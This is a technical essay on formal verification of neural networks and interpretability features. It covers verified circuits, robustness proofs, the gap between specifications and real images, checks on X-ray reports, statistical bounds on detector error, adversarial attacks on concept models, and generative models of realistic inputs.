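A circuit is a subset of a network's components that reproduces some behaviour on its own. Researchers usually check circuits on sample inputs. In the |x1 − x2| network, the first hidden neuron alone matches the network's output on every sample with x1 ≥ x2, but at x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, the neuron outputs 0 while the network outputs 1.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (ICLR 2026) uses neural network verifiers to rule out such failures over a continuous region of inputs. It considers three guarantees. The first is that the circuit agrees with the network on every input in the region. The second is that it still agrees when the components outside it take any values in a permitted range. The third is that the circuit is minimal, in one of several senses, so it has no unnecessary parts. In tests on vision models, the method found circuits with substantially stronger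 robustness guarantees than standard methods did.

If a circuit's output stays within δ of the network's output throughout a region, the circuit is a sound abstraction there. A proof that the circuit's output is at most 0.9 then shows that the network's output is at most 0.9 + δ. But proving that the outputs stay this close requires reasoning about the circuit and the full network together, which takes more computation than verifying the network once. The method saves computation only if the same circuit can then be used to check many properties over the region. It also works only on networks that existing verifiers can handle.

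### What robustness proofs rely on

None of this shows that a proof should use features people can name. *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks* (Banerjee, Singh and Singh, 2024) examines what existing local robustness proofs for image classifiers depend on. It looks at the interval that the verifier computes for each neuron in the layer before the output. The paper's tool, ProFIt, ranks these neurons by how much they could affect the result, then repeatedly disconnects half of the remaining candidates and checks whether the proof still succeeds.

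They compared ordinary training with training against attacks (PGD), training for provable robustness (CROWN-IBP) and a combination of the last two (COLT). The table gives the average number of neurons that ProFIt kept, out of the layer's total, for the smaller of two limits on pixel changes. The last column describes the pixels that most affect the highest-ranked neuron's interval.

| Training | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Pixels that matter most |
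|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.0 of 100 | 11.1 of 100 | Object and background |
| PGD | 6.0 of 1,000 | 9.7 of 100 | Mostly the object |
| CROWN-IBP | 6.2 of 100 | 5.3 of 256 | Parts of the object |
| COLT | 3.5 of 100 | 9.0 of 250 | The object, with little background |

The small numbers are some evidence that a few quantities can be enough for a proof. But a proof that uses only the small set doesn't cover the full network, because ProFIt removes the other neurons. Suppose the correct class wins by 2a − b, where a is at least 1 and b is at most 1. The margin is then at least 1, and removing b raises that bound to 2. If b could reach 3, the full network could give the wrong answer while the reduced network still passed verification. A verifier therefore has to bound all the neurons before it can identify the ones that matter.

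The last column is less encouraging for named features. A valid proof about an ordinarily trained network can depend partly on the background, and the proofs for CROWN-IBP networks, which training had made easier to verify, leave out some of the object. Banerjee and colleagues made these observations by eye, from images showing which pixels matter, and treated the whole background as irrelevant. The ranking of neurons seems reliable, since different verifiers agreed on the top neuron in more than 95 per cent of cases.

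People need named features to state a requirement, but the steps of a proof don't need them. CoVeNN's interfaces, for example, are numeric. In the network for |x1 − x2|, a proof can use the fact that the smaller hidden neuron is always 0, which doesn't correspond to anything a person would look for in the input. A proof could therefore use named features in the specification and, in its intermediate steps, whatever quantities give the tightest bounds.

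## Whether a feature means what its name says

A feature's formal definition can describe the network accurately even when the feature doesn't detect what its name says. Suppose a specification counts wheels as present when v·h ≥ t, where h is a layer's activations. A verifier can evaluate this inequality exactly. But if the inequality also holds for photographs of dinner plates and fails for muddy wheels, an engineer can't use theorems about v·h to predict what the network does with vehicles, even though the theorems are true.

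### From the detector to the scene

Suppose a verifier proves that the network behaves safely on every image on which a wheel detector fires. The proof covers every image that shows a wheel only if the detector never misses one. False alarms don't affect this coverage, though they make the proof harder.

When the feature appears in the conclusion instead, the engineer needs the opposite premise. Suppose the verifier proves that the detector fires whenever the network answers "truck". To conclude that every such picture shows wheels, the engineer must also know that D lies inside W. Misses are now harmless, but a single false alarm can make the conclusion wrong.

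Comparisons such as wheels > ears are harder to interpret. People can usually agree on whether a photograph shows wheels, but if it shows both wheels and ears, no fact about the scene determines which is "stronger". So it is unclear what premise would let us draw a conclusion about the photograph from a proof about the two strengths.

### The embedding gap

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, use the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between statements about the world and statements about vectors. They consider a program that contains a network f, a function e that encodes real objects as vectors, and a function u that decodes the network's output. A proof about the whole program has three steps:

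1. The network f has a property stated over vectors.
2. Any network with this property, combined with e and u, has a property stated over real objects.
3. Any component with the property over real objects makes the program meet its requirement.

Even a very simple feature can be given values that have no meaning. Suppose an input can only be "Yes", encoded as 0.0, or "No", encoded as 1.0. A verifier can check these as two separate cases, but ten such inputs give 1,024 combinations, so the usual shortcut is to allow every number from 0 to 1. The verifier may then report a violation at 0.97, which is neither "Yes" nor "No".

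Vehicle, the specification language from the section on joining proofs, addresses this by letting engineers write e and u into the specification. This works when e is a formula. For a camera, e is the physical process that turns a scene into pixels, including the light, the weather and the lens. Nobody can write that process down exactly, so the second step has to rely on evidence.

Engineers can narrow the gap by first specifying what the whole system must do, then deriving what the perception network must deliver, as Păsăreanu and colleagues did for the taxiing aircraft. For example, an emergency braking system must keep a minimum distance from any object, and distance is much easier to define than "pedestrian". But the condition derived for the network still relates true distances to camera images, and engineers can't state some requirements, such as stopping at a red light, without describing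 what the camera sees.

### A proof about X-ray reports

Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification*, show the gap clearly. They study models that look at a chest X-ray and draft a report. The report has a findings section, which describes what is visible, and an impression, which names diagnoses. Their system checks whether the diagnoses follow from the findings:

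1. A language model turns the findings into a list of yes/no values. Anything the findings don't mention counts as absent.
2. A set of medical rules specifies which findings are enough for which diagnosis. Another language model drafted these rules, and clinicians corrected them.
3. For each diagnosis, a solver looks for a case in which the findings and rules hold but the diagnosis does not. If there is none, the diagnosis follows.

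For example, a blunted costophrenic angle (the corner between the ribs and the diaphragm) implies a pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung. If the findings include blunting, the solver approves a diagnosis of effusion. It never uses the image, so it would also approve the diagnosis if the model had reported blunting in a healthy patient. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the guarantee as an assume-guarantee contract in which the radiologist is responsible for confirming the findings.

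They tested seven models, and between 95.6 and 99.4 per cent of the diagnoses followed from the findings. They then removed the unsupported diagnoses on two datasets that have labels for the patients' conditions. Precision rose by 0.2 to 17.8 percentage points, and recall fell by 1.0 to 9.2 points. For one model, MedGemma-27B on the CheXpert dataset, precision rose by only 0.24 points while recall fell by 6 points, because some of the removed diagnoses were correct for the patient but did not follow from the written findings.

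The same comparison reports "soundness", which the paper defines as the share of diagnoses that follow from the findings. This should be 100 per cent after filtering, but the reported values range from 93.1 to 97.8 per cent, so they must measure something else.

### Evidence that a detector is right

The most direct evidence comes from labelled images. Suppose a detector is correct on all 2,000 images in a test set. If its true error rate were p, the probability of this result would be

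(1 − p)^2000.

This probability falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.0015, so the engineer can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is at most 0.15 per cent. If only 200 of the images show wheels, the bound on the share of wheels missed is 1.5 per cent. Reducing that bound to one in a million would take about three million images of wheels without a miss.

The calculation assumes an independent and representative sample, as the probability table for TaxiNet did. It also assumes that the labels are correct and that nobody adjusted the detector after seeing the results.

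In the first step of the X-ray system, which translates findings into logic, experts checked 100 translations and found no errors. By the same calculation, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. A rate that high would matter, because the best and worst models differed by only about 4 percentage points in the share of diagnoses that followed from the findings.

A second model can act as a judge where labels are scarce. If the judge disagrees with the detector on a share q of images and is wrong on a share r, then the detector is wrong on at most q + r, because whenever the detector gives a wrong yes/no answer, the judge either disagrees or makes the same mistake. Engineers can measure q on millions of images without labels, but they need labels to measure r. The bound is never below r, so they can't use it to show that the detector is more accurate than the judge. For example,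 if q is 0.1 per cent and r is 2 per cent, the bound is 2.1 per cent. Con_spec's use of CLIP has the same limit.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends a narrower role for large general-purpose models. The models can draft specifications and suggest missing assumptions, but other methods should check the results.

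The evidence from expert review depends on what the expert reviews. An expert who names a sparse autoencoder feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly may find false alarms but can't find misses, because inputs that fail to activate the feature never appear in the sample. A radiologist who compares every report with its X-ray provides stronger evidence, because they check the premise for each patient. But experts make mistakes, and nobody can review each frame from a car's camera before the car acts on it.

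### Detectors under attack

A detector with a low error rate on ordinary images can still fail on an image constructed to fool it. Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, tested this on concept bottleneck models. These networks predict named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then compute their answer from those concepts alone.

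The attack changes pixels too slightly for people to notice. It tries to erase a concept the network had detected, without changing the network's final answer. Sinha and colleagues used 500 randomly chosen test images from each of three datasets and skipped those on which the network's answer was wrong or its concepts were inaccurate. The table gives the percentage of targeted concepts that the attack erased. For knee X-rays, where concepts are numerical ratings, a concept counts as erased if its rating changed by more than 2.

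| Training method | Digits | Birds | Knee X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts and answer together | 67 | 66 | 62 |
| Concepts first, then answer | 44 | 56 | 54 |
| Concepts first, then both | 51 | 59 | 54 |
| Together, with attacked images | 22 | 32 | 5 |
| Concepts first, then both, with attacked images | 18 | 23 | 1 |

In models without special training, the attack erased roughly half to two thirds of the concepts. In a second experiment, it added false concepts, which for birds numbered about a third of those originally detected. Because the final answer stays the same, a monitor that checks only the answer would not detect either attack. Sinha and colleagues give the example of an X-ray in which the rating for bone spurs becomes very high while the overall disease grade does not change.

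Training on attacked images helps a lot, especially for the knee X-rays. But the low figures come from the attacks the researchers ran, so a stronger attack might still succeed.

Other work suggests that a layer of named concepts does not make a network safer in general. *Interpretable but Fragile* (2026) finds that concept bottlenecks improve robustness to some geometric changes but make networks more vulnerable to attacks on the concepts. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) argues that concept values are especially easy to attack because they are even sparser than the inputs.

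An attacker may be able to disrupt a network's concepts without targeting them. *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports that ordinary attacks on vision networks change the concepts found in their layers, and that strong attacks replace some of them. But in tests by Sinha and colleagues, ordinary attacks erased at most 4 per cent of concepts. The results may differ because Sinha and colleagues used concepts labelled by people, while the other paper extracted concepts from the activations.

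Sparse autoencoder features have a similar weakness. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, changed one token (a word or part of a word) in a text and observed which features of a language model became active. They could switch more than 60 per cent of the selected features, and about 90 per cent when trying to switch them off. The attack failed on the features with the lowest activations, probably because many of these never activate on any text.

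Changing a word can change what a text is about, and then the features should change too. Li and colleagues therefore trained a simple classifier on the model's activations to check whether the general subject had stayed the same, such as whether a news headline was still about business. The classifier's miss rate rose by at most 4.5 percentage points when words were changed. This suggests that the subject usually stayed the same, but the classifier doesn't test the narrower concepts that individual features represent.

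Replacing a word with a synonym gave a more encouraging result. The set of most active features lost about 30 per cent of its members, but none of the individual features Li and colleagues selected switched on or off. A specification that depends on one strongly active feature may therefore be more stable under ordinary rewording than one that depends on the whole set.

A verifier could replace some of this testing. If a person has labelled a photograph as showing wheels, the verifier can try to prove that the detector fires on every image within a small distance of that photograph. The label applies to all of these infinitely many images, provided that no change of that size removes the wheels. This is a local robustness proof about the detector, so it has to include the encoder, the part of the network that feature-level methods are meant to leave out.

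### Which images can occur

Even with a perfect detector, researchers must still decide which images the proof should cover. There is little reason to include images the network will never see, but nobody has an exact description of those it will see. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that no established method can model the range of real-world images mathematically. Researchers use several substitutes.

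**Ranges seen in data.** According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the most common approach is to draw a small region around each training input. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) finds that the regions a verifier can prove are often too small to contain the test images, and proposes using patterns of active and inactive neurons instead. *AutoSpec* (2024) learns regions with a decision tree and judges them by their accuracy, how much of the input space they cover, and how tightly they limit the output.

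The boxes that Mangal and colleagues drew around activations are larger, but new images can still fall outside them. Suppose an engineer records the smallest and largest values of one neuron on n images. A new image from the same source has a probability of at most 2/(n + 1) of giving a value outside this range. For 512 neurons, the probability that at least one value falls outside its range is at most 1,024/(n + 1). With 2,000 images this bound is 51 per cent, and lowering it to 1 per cent takes about 102,000 images. The true probability may be much lower, since neurons often vary together, but the engineer would have to measure it on new images.

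**Changes with a formula.** Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2022), in *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, start from one photograph x and change its hue, saturation, lightness, brightness or contrast. If f(x, δ) is the photograph after a change of size δ, the region is

{f(x, δ) : 0 ≤ δ ≤ δmax}.

Brightness has an exact definition over pixels, so the specification needs no detector, and the name can't be wrong. The region of images to verify has only one dimension for each kind of change. A box around it in pixel space would be much too large, because it would include images where one pixel brightens and its neighbour does not. Verifiers can avoid this by adding the change to the network as a first layer.

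For large changes, the verifier has to split the range of δ into pieces. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen's tool, VeeP, uses the pieces it has already tried to choose the size of the next one. It estimates how much of the range the verifier proves per second with the formula

V(δ) = αδe^(−βδ),

which is highest at δ = 1/β. VeeP also predicts how large a piece can be before the proof fails. With a limit of 90 minutes, it proved at least 96 per cent of the largest provable range on average, in 29 minutes. Branch-and-bound proved 74 per cent in 54 minutes.

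These proofs cover a few kinds of change to one photograph, but not a different truck or the same truck from another angle. Real dusk also alters shadows and camera noise, which a brightness formula doesn't capture.

**Generative models.** A model that produces images can also define which images are realistic, as in the competition's taxiway benchmark. *Specifying Global Robustness using Generative Models* proposed this in 2019. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Katz, Corso and colleagues applied the idea to an aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. They trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to make images that a second network can't distinguish from the training images.

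The generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers for other variation, such as how visible the centre-line dashes are. It returns an 8-by-16-pixel image, which goes to the steering network. The verifier therefore varies four inputs instead of 128 pixels. Katz, Corso and colleagues divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells, bounded the steering angle in each, and calculated which cells the aircraft could reach next. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position if its heading error is reasonably small. If the heading error starts below 10 degrees, the aircraft also settles near the centre within 16 seconds.

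The 10,000 training images came from a flight simulator and showed one 200-metre stretch of runway. The proof may not cover even these images, because the generator is unlikely to reproduce any of them exactly. Katz, Corso and colleagues used a verifier to find the closest generated image to each training image. Their recall measure is the share of training images that lie within a chosen distance of a generated one. An engineer could cover those images by proving that the aircraft stays safe even if every generated image changes by up to that distance. The researchers leave this combination of generated images and pixel noise to future work.

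In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), each of the model's extra numbers is a physical quantity, such as the lighting, so an engineer can tell which conditions a proof covers. A range for the extra numbers in a GAN doesn't correspond to any clear set of conditions. The model's images are also closer to the simulated camera's. For colour images of a road, the model scores 0.823 on a measure of structural similarity, where identical images score 1. An earlier GAN with about 130 times as many parameters scores 0.489.

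They tested whether a car brakes in time for a stationary obstacle when it starts from each of 10,000 small ranges of distance and speed. With an older greyscale GAN, they proved 6,536 safe and found failures in the other 3,464, while the best previous method had left 38 per cent unresolved. With their own colour model, they proved 4,677 safe, found failures in 3,498 and left 1,825 unresolved, most of which they had yet to analyse. This took 550 hours on a graphics processor. They acknowledge that all the images came from a simulator and that no formal guarantee relates their model to a real camera.

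The generated images may not have to match the camera pixel by pixel. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) notes that the camera affects the vehicle only through the controller, so a generated image is good enough if it leads to the same action as the real one. This premise is weaker and easier to test, but it applies to only one controller, so engineers would have to repeat the test after retraining the controller. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that the guarantee is only as good as the generative model, which holds for every version of the premise.

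A run-time monitor, like the one Cheng and colleagues proposed, warns when the proof doesn't cover an input, so realistic inputs don't have to be described in advance. Zheng and colleagues want perception systems to report "unknown" when their assumptions fail, and a simpler, verified controller to take over when a monitor detects danger. This requires a safe fallback, such as stopping, which is possible for a taxiing aircraft but not for one in the air.

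A monitor on activations misses attacked images whose activations fall inside the region it accepts. Zheng and colleagues say that the link between observations and symbols such as "pedestrian" is often incomplete in open environments, and that perception alone can't remove the resulting uncertainty.

### What a conditional proof is worth

A proof that depends on unproven premises still limits where errors can come from. Suppose a verifier proves that a car's network outputs a brake command whenever the pedestrian detector fires and the activations lie in a given region. If the network fails to brake for a pedestrian, and the verifier and its model of the network are correct, then either the detector missed the pedestrian or the activations left the region. The probability of failure is at most the sum of the probabilities of these two events. If neither happens on 2,000 random images of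 pedestrians, each probability is at most 0.15 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, so the probability of failure is at most 0.30 per cent with at least 90 per cent confidence.

But an engineer could also run the whole network on the same 2,000 images. If it outputs a braking command every time, the engineer can conclude with 95 per cent confidence, without a proof, that the failure rate is at most 0.15 per cent. For a single decision on ordinary images, the proof therefore adds little to a test.

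Feature-based verification adds more when testing the requirement directly is expensive. To test whether a car stops in time, engineers have to drive it towards obstacles at many speeds and distances, whereas testing a feature detector requires only labelled images. Separating the sources of error also shows where other safeguards would help. Radar can detect a pedestrian the camera missed, and a monitor can detect activations outside the region the proof covers.

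In the X-ray system, the solver checks the step from findings to diagnoses in milliseconds, so a radiologist can concentrate on whether the findings match the image. This helps only if the radiologist still examines the image carefully, and they might be less careful when a report is marked as verified. Singh and colleagues did not test whether radiologists catch more errors with the system than without it.
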